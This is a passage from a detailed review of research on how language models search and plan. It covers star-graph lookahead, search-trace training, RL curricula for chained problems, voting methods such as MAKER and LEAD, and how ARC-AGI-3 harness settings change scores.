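*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that training a model to predict more than one upcoming token failed on a star graph with five paths of length five, while training it to predict the order of upcoming tokens succeeded. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports nearly 100% accuracy on star graphs with up to seven paths for models that also learned to predict their own next internal state.

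### How far ahead can a model look without writing?

The star-graph failures seem to conflict with the success of path merging. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) attributes the difference to the mix of training problems. Saparov and colleagues included short searches as well as long ones, so a model could learn the short ones first and build on them. Xu and colleagues instead trained each model on star graphs of a single depth. They asked only for the first point on the correct path, so the model had no later tokens to predict and the Clever Hans cheat could not interfere.

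Even so, a small transformer trained from scratch could learn to look only three steps ahead, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B could look only five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven when its prompt included examples. These figures are generous, because a model counted as reaching a depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one of the numbers of paths tested.

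The limit appears to come mainly from learning. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, even though models trained on five steps learned a method that worked for up to eight. When the models could write out the path backward from the goal, they solved graphs needing 20 steps after only 20 training updates.

More recent models can do much more without a chain of thought. In September 2026, researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on short-answer tasks for which they had GPT-5.5 results. The model had to answer each one with a single token, with no reasoning before it.

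| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Tower of London (moving pieces between pegs) | 37% | 70% |
| Logic puzzles | 3% | 35% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (a number grid with arithmetic clues) | 3% | 15% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

GPT-6 Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake. This is consistent with the limits on a single pass, which apply to chains of unbounded length, but it shows that a depth measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next. The result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.4's seven steps, because a star graph also requires the model to work out which end to start from.

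The difference between lookups and Sudoku fits the idea that single-pass computation suits some problems much better than others. In a chain of lookups, each result determines the next, whereas in Sudoku and KenKen many cells constrain one another, and a hard grid may require the solver to try a digit and withdraw it later. The chess result complicates this explanation, because chess puzzles usually require looking ahead, yet GPT-6 Astra's score more than doubled. The model may have calculated the moves internally or recognized familiar patterns, but which it did cannot be determined from accuracy alone.

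## Does training on search help?

Published solutions rarely include the wrong turns that came before them. A worked answer to a Countdown game, for example, shows only the moves that reach the target, so a model trained on such answers sees few examples of recovering from a bad move. *Stream of Search (SoS)* tested whether including the mistakes in the training data helps.

The researchers wrote 12 search programs for the four-number game. Some searched depth-first, while others searched level by level and kept only the most promising states. Each program wrote out its search as text, including the moves it tried and its returns to earlier states. The researchers trained a transformer with 250 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 of these records. They trained a second model of the same size on only a correct solution to each of the same games.

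The model trained on searches solved 51.3% of new games, and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%. Only 57% of the search records reached the target, so the model trained on them had seen far fewer solved games. Guo and colleagues' fine-tuning test also used only clean solutions, each of the shortest possible length, and it barely improved Llama 3.1 8B on long series of swaps.

Further training let the model solve some games that the programs it had copied could not. Training it on its own successful attempts at the training games raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points after three rounds. A form of reinforcement learning that also favored short searches added about 6 points. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a sample of training games whose original recorded search had failed, but only about 4% of those that none of the 12 programs could solve.

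A large weakness of the comparison is that the model that searched used much more computation on each game. A search record can run to thousands of tokens, while a clean solution takes a few lines. With the same computation, the other model could have made many separate attempts.

### One long search or many short attempts

Qin and colleagues ran that fairer comparison. They trained small transformers from scratch, mainly one with 17 million parameters for Countdown and one with 38 million for Sudoku. They trained a backtracking model on complete records of depth-first search, and a direct model on only the successful paths from those records, which limited it to games that the depth-first program had solved.

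On 200 new puzzles of each kind, the backtracking model wrote one search of up to 4,096 tokens per puzzle. The direct model wrote many independent answers to each puzzle, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct. This method, called parallel sampling, needs a program that can pick out the correct answer, which is easy to write for both games.

The researchers matched the two models by number of arithmetic operations because long texts take more computation per token, as the model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. A single text of 4,096 tokens needs about 8.4 million comparisons in each layer, while eight texts of 512 tokens need about 1.05 million in total. Other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length, so the difference in total computation is much smaller than eightfold.

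When both models used the same amount of computation, the direct model did better on Countdown and the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. The Countdown result reverses the ranking in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, where each model had one attempt.

The backtracking model did poorly on Countdown partly because it copied the mistakes of the depth-first program that produced its training records. It tended to take many wrong turns on the same games as the program did. The direct model usually found a solution within ten attempts, and the games it solved easily were often different ones. Making the backtracking model larger did not help, since it was already close to the limit set by its training records, which solved only 57% of games. The direct model kept improving as it grew from 3 million to 144 million parameters.

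The other cause was that the records spelled out every step. A model trained on them learns to write down even what it could work out internally. To test this, the researchers removed the last step before each endpoint from the records, so that the model had to look one move ahead without writing. This version performed about as well as the direct model. With the full 4,096 tokens, it solved 124 of the 200 games, while the original solved 102. The researchers' table shows that it missed 19 games that the original solved, although their text says it solved all of them.

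They also tried training on a mixture of 32 search strategies, which improved results, but the model still fell short of the direct one. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) instead uses the steps of a correct solution as subgoals while the model generates its own searches. The resulting text still contains exploration, but that exploration moves toward the solution.

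Qin and colleagues attribute backtracking's advantage on Sudoku to the depth of the search. A four-number Countdown game is only three moves deep, so starting again discards little work. A hard Sudoku needs 50 to 60 correct entries, and a model that starts again loses the correct entries along with the wrong ones.

They tested this by making Countdown deeper and Sudoku shallower. In the deeper Countdown, the player had to make a fifth number from four others, then use it with three more to reach the final target. The direct model's lead shrank, and at some budgets it disappeared. In the shallower Sudoku, which had ten more cells filled in, the 38-million-parameter backtracking model's lead shrank, but the results for a smaller model were unclear. Depth probably isn't the whole explanation, because the quality of the records also differed. The Sudoku program solved 98% of its puzzles, which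 left the model imitating it much more room to improve.

### What a perfect imitator can miss

A model can copy a good procedure almost perfectly and still fail to learn parts of it that look trivial. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small transformer on the 15-puzzle, a larger version of the 8-puzzle with 15 sliding tiles on a 4 × 4 grid. A conventional program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to produce the program's moves when given the starting board.

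The model then solved 99.9% of 3,000 new boards, and in 2,996 cases it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from the solution, it made a few pointless moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It failed the same way on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

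Bhatia traces the failure to the training boards. Random boards are nearly always well scrambled, and only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. Every training solution still passes through a board one move from the end, and the model handles that position well when it gets there by playing. But it fails when the same position is the starting board, so it has not learned a rule that gives the right move regardless of how a position arose. More varied starting boards might well fix this, as a balanced mix of problems did for transformers that otherwise failed to learn graph search.

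### Rewarding success instead of imitation

A model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't need to copy a teacher. Qin and colleagues continued training both Countdown models with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favors attempts scoring above the average for the same problem. They used the same games as before, so neither model saw new ones.

The backtracking model improved at every budget. With 4,096 tokens it solved nearly 70% of the test games, compared with 57% for the depth-first search it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes no longer resembled that of the search. The direct model improved mainly on its first attempt, which now solved just over 40% of games. Further attempts added little because its attempts had become so alike. The games it now solved on the first attempt were ones it could previously solve given up to 64 attempts.

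A model's habits before reinforcement learning also affect how much it gains. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two general language models of about 3 billion parameters that were given the same training on Countdown. Both started with low scores, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

The researchers looked for four habits in the models' text: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama from the start, and it checked and backtracked more as it improved. Llama rarely showed them at any stage. The two models differ in many ways, so the link between these habits and improvement could have been a coincidence. To test it, the researchers changed Llama's habits directly.

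Researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write Countdown examples that showed chosen habits, and briefly trained Llama on them before reinforcement learning. Llama then improved as much as Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with meaningless placeholder text did not help, so longer answers don't explain the improvement. Examples in which every solution was wrong worked just as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Rewarding right answers can make a model more accurate, but only by strengthening behavior that the model already sometimes produces.

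Llama could also learn the habits from material other than Countdown. In another test, it first trained on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text selected for these habits and rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers, and it again caught up with Qwen. Training on text prepared in the same way but with few of the habits led to only limited improvement.

These interventions are good evidence that the habits cause part of the gain, but they don't show which habits matter on other tasks. After Llama had learned all four, reinforcement learning on Countdown strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened the other two. Subgoals might help more on a task with a clearer structure. Late in training, Qwen stopped commenting on its checks and tried one combination after another, so counting written habits can miss a search that is still going on.

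### Chaining short problems into long ones

Countdown rewards a model for finding a solution. Long tasks also require it to keep track of earlier results, but such tasks with checkable answers are scarce, so two groups made their own by linking short problems.

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, used GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. In a chain, each answer supplies a number for the next problem, as in this shortened version of their example:

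```
1. Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes.
   How much does she earn?                               $10
2. A wallet costs 10 × answer 1. Betty has half of that
   and receives $15 and then $30. How much is missing?    $5
3. James writes a letter of (answer 2) pages to each of
   2 friends, twice a week. How many pages a year?       1,040
```

The model gets a reward only if the last answer is correct, so a model that almost never solves a long chain learns almost nothing from it. The starting model, Qwen-2.5-3B Instruct, solved 3.6% of chains with five problems. If every chain were equally hard, about three quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, leaving the training method no better attempt to favor in those groups.

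The researchers avoided this by starting with single problems and adding one problem to the chains at each stage. They compared this curriculum with other ways of spending the same amount of computation:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 problems | 3 problems | 5 problems | 8 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 0% |
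| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Lengths 1 to 5, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lengths 1 to 5, in order | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Only the gradual curriculum helped much, and it also helped on chains longer than any in training. The model still failed on nine out of ten chains of length five.

The results also bear on the formula p<sup>H</sup>. At 82.8% per problem, the starting model should have solved 69% of two-problem chains, but it solved 35%. Motwani and colleagues therefore add a second factor:

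s<sub>j</sub> = p × σ<sub>j</sub> × s<sub>j−1</sub>

s<sub>j</sub> is the chance that the model gets every problem through problem j correct, p is its accuracy on a single problem, and σ<sub>j</sub> measures how well it handles whatever else it needs at that point in a chain, such as keeping track of earlier answers. The scores imply that the curriculum raised σ<sub>2</sub> from 0.51 to 0.79, while p rose only from 0.83 to 0.86. Most of the gain on pairs of problems therefore came from handling the chain better.

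The researchers expect σ to fall as chains get longer, but it does not fall steadily in their results. For the second to fifth problems, the starting model's values work out to about 0.51, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64. Some of this variation may arise because replacing a number in a problem can make the arithmetic harder.

They also prove that, under their model, the number of attempts needed to train directly on long chains grows exponentially with length, while a curriculum needs only polynomial growth. The proof assumes that each position in a chain depends on its own set of parameters and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages. Real networks share parameters between skills, so the proof explains why a curriculum can help but doesn't predict by how much.

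The training also improved accuracy on some other tasks. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.2% on the MATH-500 test and from 5.1% to 10.5% on the 2024 AIME, or from about 1.5 to 3 of its 30 problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single problems reached 66.2% and 6.9% on the same two tests. Accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1% on propositional logic and from 15% to 22.5% on finding the largest island in a grid. Scores fell slightly on geometry and on the Game of Life, a grid that changes by fixed rules. None of these tasks measures backtracking directly, so the gains are better evidence of improvement in long reasoning than in search.

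*R-HORIZON* (2025) links harder problems in much the same way. DeepSeek-R1, one of the 25 reasoning models it tested, solved 87.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME one at a time but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its accuracy on each problem had stayed the same, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. The models tended to spend too many tokens on the first problems, seldom rechecked earlier answers, and sometimes stopped after answering only part of the chain.

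Its researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Training | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, pairs | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 48.3% | 16.4% | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Single problems | 57.9% | 16.7% | 95.6% | 8.4% |
| Pairs | 65.4% | 34.1% | 95.4% | 21.4% |
| Chains of four | 62.9% | 34.8% | 94.6% | 50.6% |

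Ordinary training on single problems made the model better at single problems and slightly worse at chains of eight. Training on chains of four raised the score on chains of eight to over 50%. Training on chains had a smaller effect on single problems across four mathematics tests than in the AIME 2024 column. Training on pairs beat ordinary training by an average of 1.8 percentage points across the four tests, and training on chains of four did slightly worse than ordinary training.

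Rewarding the model only when both answers in a pair were correct, instead of checking only the last one, raised its average score on chains from 36.5% to 40.2%. This is modest evidence that feedback on intermediate results helps a model keep an accurate record.

### New ability or better aim?

If a model solves more problems after reinforcement learning, it may have gained a new ability or may just be using an old one more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

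The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better with tens or hundreds of attempts on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter original model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

For example, suppose a model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 5% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained one solves only the first.

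Lucky guesses could inflate the original models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that were rarely solved. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was valid. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because the code has to pass a set of tests. They conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning makes good solutions more likely but does not create them, and often narrows the range of problems a model can solve. By contrast, they found that training on a stronger model's reasoning can add new methods.

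The direct Countdown model fits this account, since reinforcement learning only made it faster at games it could already solve. Motwani and colleagues present their curriculum as a counterexample. On chains of six to eight problems, their trained model stayed well ahead of the original model even with 128 attempts, while the advantage from ordinary reinforcement learning disappeared. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same argument.

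The counterexample shows that the narrowing is not inevitable. It can't show that the original model was unable to solve the problem, because 128 attempts will usually miss a solution that the model produces once in 10,000. Yue and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, which is that even random text would eventually contain a correct answer given enough attempts. The line between a new ability and a very unlikely old one therefore depends on how many attempts one counts.

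The distinction matters less for long tasks because gains in step accuracy compound. Increasing step accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the success rate on a 100-step task from about 1 in 38,000 to more than 1 in 3, even though the model could already do each individual step.

These experiments used open models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on a narrow set of problems. They do not establish what the much larger training runs behind Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 achieved. Yue and colleagues suggest that more training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce abilities that they did not find in their test.

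### Small networks that revise a whole answer

A language model that writes a wrong digit into a Sudoku has to continue from text that contains the error. Two projects from 2025 avoided this by training networks to revise the entire grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, from Sapient Intelligence, has 27 million parameters, and the Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung, has at most about 7 million.

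The Tiny Recursive Model stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. The same small network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and then repeats the process. During training, it revises its answer for up to 16 rounds, and each round's answer is compared with the correct grid, so the network is trained to correct its own unfinished answers. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model works similarly but uses two linked networks, one of which updates more often than the other.

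Both projects trained a separate network for each kind of puzzle on only 1,000 examples, although for Sudoku they multiplied these by shuffling digits and rearranging the grid. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported these scores on very hard Sudoku boards and on 30 × 30 mazes that require the shortest path:

| Network | Sudoku | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 55.0% | 74.5% |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 74.7% | 85.3% |
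| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 87.4% | 0% |

The large reasoning models in the same comparison, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored zero on both. But they had no special training on these puzzles and had to write out their answers as text.

The repeated revision seems to matter more than the two-network design. ARC Prize, the organization behind the ARC reasoning tests, tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on those puzzles and found that an ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well, while the outer loop of revisions contributed a lot to performance. The simpler Tiny Recursive Model's higher scores also suggest this.

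When the network revises a grid, it can change a wrong digit without backtracking to the point where it entered that digit, and its memory doesn't fill up with failed branches. But it keeps no list of the grids it has tried, so it could return to the same wrong one.

The main objection to these networks is that they are too specialized. The version that does best on Sudoku cannot solve a single maze, and neither network can read a new puzzle's rules from a written description. A conventional program also solves any ordinary Sudoku exactly, in a fraction of a second. Still, the networks show that a model with very few parameters can learn to solve tightly constrained puzzles, so a lack of parameters is unlikely to be why the large models fail on the same boards.

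## Does it help to run the search outside the model?

A conventional program can keep track of the current state and the states still to try, and call the model only to propose a next step or judge a state. Each call then starts from an exact state, and the model's input contains no failed branches.

Having a program track the state is not enough by itself. No model solved an 8-puzzle when a program tracked the board and listed the legal moves, and DeepSeek V3.2 gained only six percentage points on hard Bridges puzzles from board tracking. The more successful designs also have the program decide which states to keep, check answers or combine several of them.

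### Tree of Thoughts

Yao, Yu and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in May 2023, when GPT-4 was the strongest public model. Their main test was the Game of 24, in which the program ran a loop:

1. For each state on its list, the model proposes possible operations and writes down the numbers that remain.
2. The model rates how likely each new set of numbers is to reach 24.
3. The program keeps the five sets with the best ratings and discards the others.
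4. The loop repeats until only one number is left.

In a Countdown game with the numbers 96, 11, 78 and 22 and a target of 16, such a program might hold the pairs (18, 11) and (18, 2) after two rounds. If the model classifies the first pair as unable to make 16, the program drops it and continues with the second, so the model never has to backtrack within its own text.

GPT-4 solved 4% of the games with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. Much of that gain came from more attempts, since at least one of 100 separate chains of thought was correct in 49% of games. The rating is the weak point, because if the model gives a low rating to the only state that leads to a solution, the program discards that state and cannot get it back. In a crossword test, GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct partial grids because they contained rare words it did not recognize.

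Reasoning models no longer need the outer loop for the Game of 24. In the test by Peng and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 98% of the solvable puzzles without it.

### A checker that is always right

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models cannot plan reliably or check their own plans, but are useful for suggesting plans. In their scheme, LLM-Modulo, the model writes a complete plan and outside critics examine it. Some critics are exact programs that test whether every action is possible and whether the plan reaches its goal. Others judge matters such as style. If a critic finds a fault, the system adds a description of the fault to the prompt and asks the model for another plan.

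Every plan that leaves this loop has passed the exact checks, however unreliable the model is, but the loop may never find one. Someone also has to write the checker, which is easy for Countdown but hard for a task such as planning a product launch.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested how the checker affects GPT-4's results on the Game of 24, graph coloring and planning problems. On the first two tasks, GPT-4 did worse when it criticized and revised its own answers than when it answered once. An exact checker improved results substantially, but most of the improvement remained when the program asked for another answer without explaining what was wrong. The model was mostly producing varied guesses for the checker to filter, much as in parallel sampling.

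On trip planning, a harder test with many constraints, LLM-Modulo raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate more than fourfold, but only to about one trip in five. All these results come from models without long reasoning training. They give good reason to use an exact checker when one exists, but they are poor evidence of how well current models can check their own answers.

### A million moves without an error

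MAKER, a system published by Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues in November 2025, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 = 1,048,575 moves correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, which Pushkin and Abbé describe as significantly weaker than the models they tested.

Each call asked for one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. The program sent the same request several times, counted identical answers as votes, and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. Unusually long or wrongly formatted responses were signs that the model had become confused, so the program discarded them before the vote and asked again instead of trying to repair them.

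Voting reduces errors quickly because a wrong answer has to win repeatedly. Suppose that a model gives the right answer with probability p and that all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case. For every sequence of votes in which the wrong answer gets k votes ahead, there is a mirror-image sequence in which the right answer does. The two sequences differ by k votes, so the wrong one is ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup> times as likely. The chance of choosing the right move is therefore

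P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)<sup>k</sup>)

At p = 99.8%, the error rate is 1 in 500 with a lead of one vote, about 1 in 250,000 with a lead of two, and about 1 in 124 million with a lead of three. The table gives the resulting chance of making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

| Accuracy of one answer | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | Practically zero | 1.5% | 99.2% | Over 99.9% |
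| 99% | Practically zero | Practically zero | 34% | 98.9% |
| 90% | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |

Voting this way takes a very large number of calls. A lead of three takes at least three calls per move, so a model with 99.8% accuracy needs about 3.2 million calls for the whole puzzle. To have a 99% chance of finishing, a model with 90% accuracy needs a lead of nine and about 11 calls per move, and one with 60% accuracy needs a lead of 46 and about 230 calls per move. Longer tasks need only slightly more calls per step. At 99% accuracy, making the task ten times longer raises the required lead by only about half a vote.

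The researchers supplied MAKER's procedure, so its success doesn't show that language models can plan. No call had to search, and a short conventional program could produce the same million moves in seconds. The result is more informative in the dispute over the Apple study, whose models collapsed at about eight disks even when their prompt contained a complete procedure. MAKER shows that a weaker model can apply such a rule reliably if it gets one step at a time and enough votes, so the earlier collapse doesn't show that models were unable to apply the rule.

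People also divided the puzzle into steps for MAKER, and a new problem doesn't come already divided. In a search, the majority can be wrong. If most calls in the Countdown game return 22 − 11 = 11 because it looks reasonable, adding votes makes the program more likely to enter the dead end.

### Steps that the majority gets wrong

The calculation for MAKER also assumes that every step is about equally easy. This was roughly true of the Tower of Hanoi, but not of Checker Jumping, where a few moves caused nearly all the errors that Pushkin and Abbé recorded. If the right answer to such a move gets only 45% of the votes and one wrong answer gets the rest, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer a 35% chance of winning, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 12%.

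Splitting the task into single moves makes such an error permanent. The next call receives only the new position, which may be wrong, so the model has no earlier position to return to. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck. Their method, LEAD, keeps the short calls but also has the model look a few moves ahead.

For each move, LEAD first prompts the model for eight separate answers and accepts the move if all eight agree. If they don't, it prompts the model to predict the next eight moves from the current position and from each of the two or three positions before it, depending on the model. Each prediction includes the disputed move and counts as one vote on it. LEAD collects votes until one answer leads by three.

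The table shows the share of games that GPT-5.2 solved. All three methods used the same strategy in the prompt.

| Checkers of each color | One answer per move | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 87% |
| 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved nearly every game with 16 checkers of each color but none with 15, even though the larger game takes 33 more moves. Failure depended more on a few bad steps than on the length of the game. With 12 checkers of each color, o4-mini solved 16% of games using voting alone and 52% using LEAD.

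Pushkin and Abbé's measurements around step 63, the hardest move in the 15-checker game, show how the earlier positions help. GPT-5.2 got the move right only half the time when it started its prediction at that step, 74% of the time when it started one step earlier, and every time in their sample when it started two or three steps earlier. Each round of LEAD therefore includes two votes that are almost certainly correct and two that may be wrong, so the wrong answer can at best tie.

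Once GPT-5.2 had begun a correct line, it tended to stay on it. This suggests that this step helped more by letting the model approach the difficult position from an easier one than by letting it notice trouble ahead. For o4-mini, looking ahead slightly lowered average accuracy but improved the hardest moves.

LEAD prevents some errors, but it cannot backtrack to undo one, because the program never takes back a move it has accepted. It can also miss errors at the steps where the model is most often wrong. If a model makes the same mistake 90% of the time at some step, all eight initial answers will agree on it in 43% of cases, and LEAD will accept it without looking ahead.

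A simpler change, having a program update the row exactly, might have removed most of the errors. When o4-mini voted 32 times on each step, its accuracy at choosing a move and writing out the new row was close to its accuracy when it was given the move and only had to write the row, so copying the row was what limited it. Pushkin and Abbé left that job to the model because they were testing execution. They also found that different models failed on different steps, so a vote among several models might work better than a vote among copies of one, though they did not test this.

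### The first choice matters most

Checker Jumping requires no planning when the model is given a strategy. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which the model has to choose its own path through a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. To find where the director of a film was born, for example, the model would go from the film to the director and then to a birthplace. The researchers gave the model a part of the graph that always contained a correct path.

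Every version used Llama 3.1 8B and differed only in how the system chose its next link. The single-step version took the link with the best immediate score. Beam search kept several partial paths with the best scores so far, much as Tree of Thoughts does. The lookahead version followed each option for a few steps and evaluated it by where it led.

All three did worse on questions that needed longer paths, but lookahead's performance declined most slowly. Beam search helped only a little. The researchers also built traps, links that score well at first but lead to a poor part of the graph. The single-step and beam versions often fell into a trap on the first move and rarely recovered, while lookahead fell into one much less often.

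All three versions performed equally well when the researchers made them begin with a correct link, and all three failed when they had to begin with a trap. This is strong evidence that early choices caused the difference between the versions in this task. Lookahead helped the system avoid traps but not escape from one it had already entered.

Wang and colleagues prove that a system that chooses links by their immediate score can miss an arbitrarily large reward. If link A scores higher than link B, one can build a graph in which A leads to a dead end and B leads to the reward. Keeping more paths doesn't solve this, because one can add enough higher-scoring dead ends to push B off the list. In some of these graphs, looking one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

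These are worst-case results, and they apply to lookahead too. A designer who knows that a system looks three steps ahead can place the reward at the fourth step. The usual remedy is to use more computation and plan again after every move. FLARE, the researchers' own method, does both with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations, uses their results to evaluate the first choice and explores promising branches further. With FLARE, Llama 3.1 8B often did better than GPT-4o using ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

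The paper's title claims more than the experiments show. The theorems define reasoning as choosing the action with the best immediate score, but a reasoning model can compare several futures in its chain of thought before it acts. It is unclear whether these comparisons are useful, since the models Chen and colleagues studied in a four-in-a-row game wrote out future moves that had little effect on their choices. The diagnostic experiments also used a small model from 2024 and gave the lookahead system exact knowledge of where each link led, which it would have to guess in many real tasks.

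### What a test setup remembers

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, shows how much a score can depend on the program around the model. It consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, where the player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how few actions a model needs compared with people. The Decoder reported that all frontier models scored below 1% at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

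In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed part of its models' poor performance to the official setup, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest messages.

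OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the reasoning between actions and summarized older text instead of deleting it, a method called compaction. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. It did not report the effect of each setting separately.

MAKER worked well despite discarding the history because, in the Tower of Hanoi, the disks, the previous move and the supplied rule are enough to determine the next move. The screen of an unfamiliar game doesn't show what the player has learned about the rules or what it was planning to do, so a model that loses its earlier reasoning has to work these out again. The 8-puzzle test with a list of legal moves had the same flaw.

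ARC Prize now uses two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard one is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one, called Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. Neither setup searches on the model's behalf or suggests moves. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of games that is not public. The adapted runs cost about $17,000 to $23,000 each, and the standard runs cost about $26,000 to $50,000 each.

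| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Reasoning effort made a large difference on the standard setup and almost none on the adapted one. We would expect this if the standard setup forces the model to rebuild its understanding at each turn, since more effort would help it do so. But retained reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the setups. With reasoning effort set to none, the adapted setup still scored 61.5 percentage points higher, although the model should then have had little or no hidden reasoning to retain. Compaction, or some other difference in how the setups handle the conversation, probably accounts for part of the gap. Changing one setting at a time would show how much.

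A model can also keep a compact record when it has somewhere to write one, as GPT-6 Astra did. In its notes for one game, ARC Prize found the entry "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two mechanisms in order. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Better models also account for much of the progress since March. OpenAI lists 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6 Astra used an adapted setup and GPT-5.6 Sol used the standard one. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. If that setup did not change between the two tests, the newer model added about 55 percentage points and the adapted setup added another 37.

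By November, the strongest models had nearly perfect scores on the adapted setup. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the standard and adapted scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but only the standard score for Claude Fable 5.2. Fable's adapted score comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the setup, but its scores for the other two models match the adapted scores in *ARC Prize 2026*.

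| Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The setup even changes which model ranks first. ARC Prize defended its standard setup in July as the fairer way to compare companies, according to The Decoder. It is fair in that every model gets the same interface, but it doesn't measure the performance people get from a product that keeps the reasoning. The 29.7-point gap for GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore better evidence of the effect of lost context than of a limit on the model's ability to plan.

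These general memory settings differ from a program that people write for one game. The Decoder reported that, in a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with the help of a hand-made program, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

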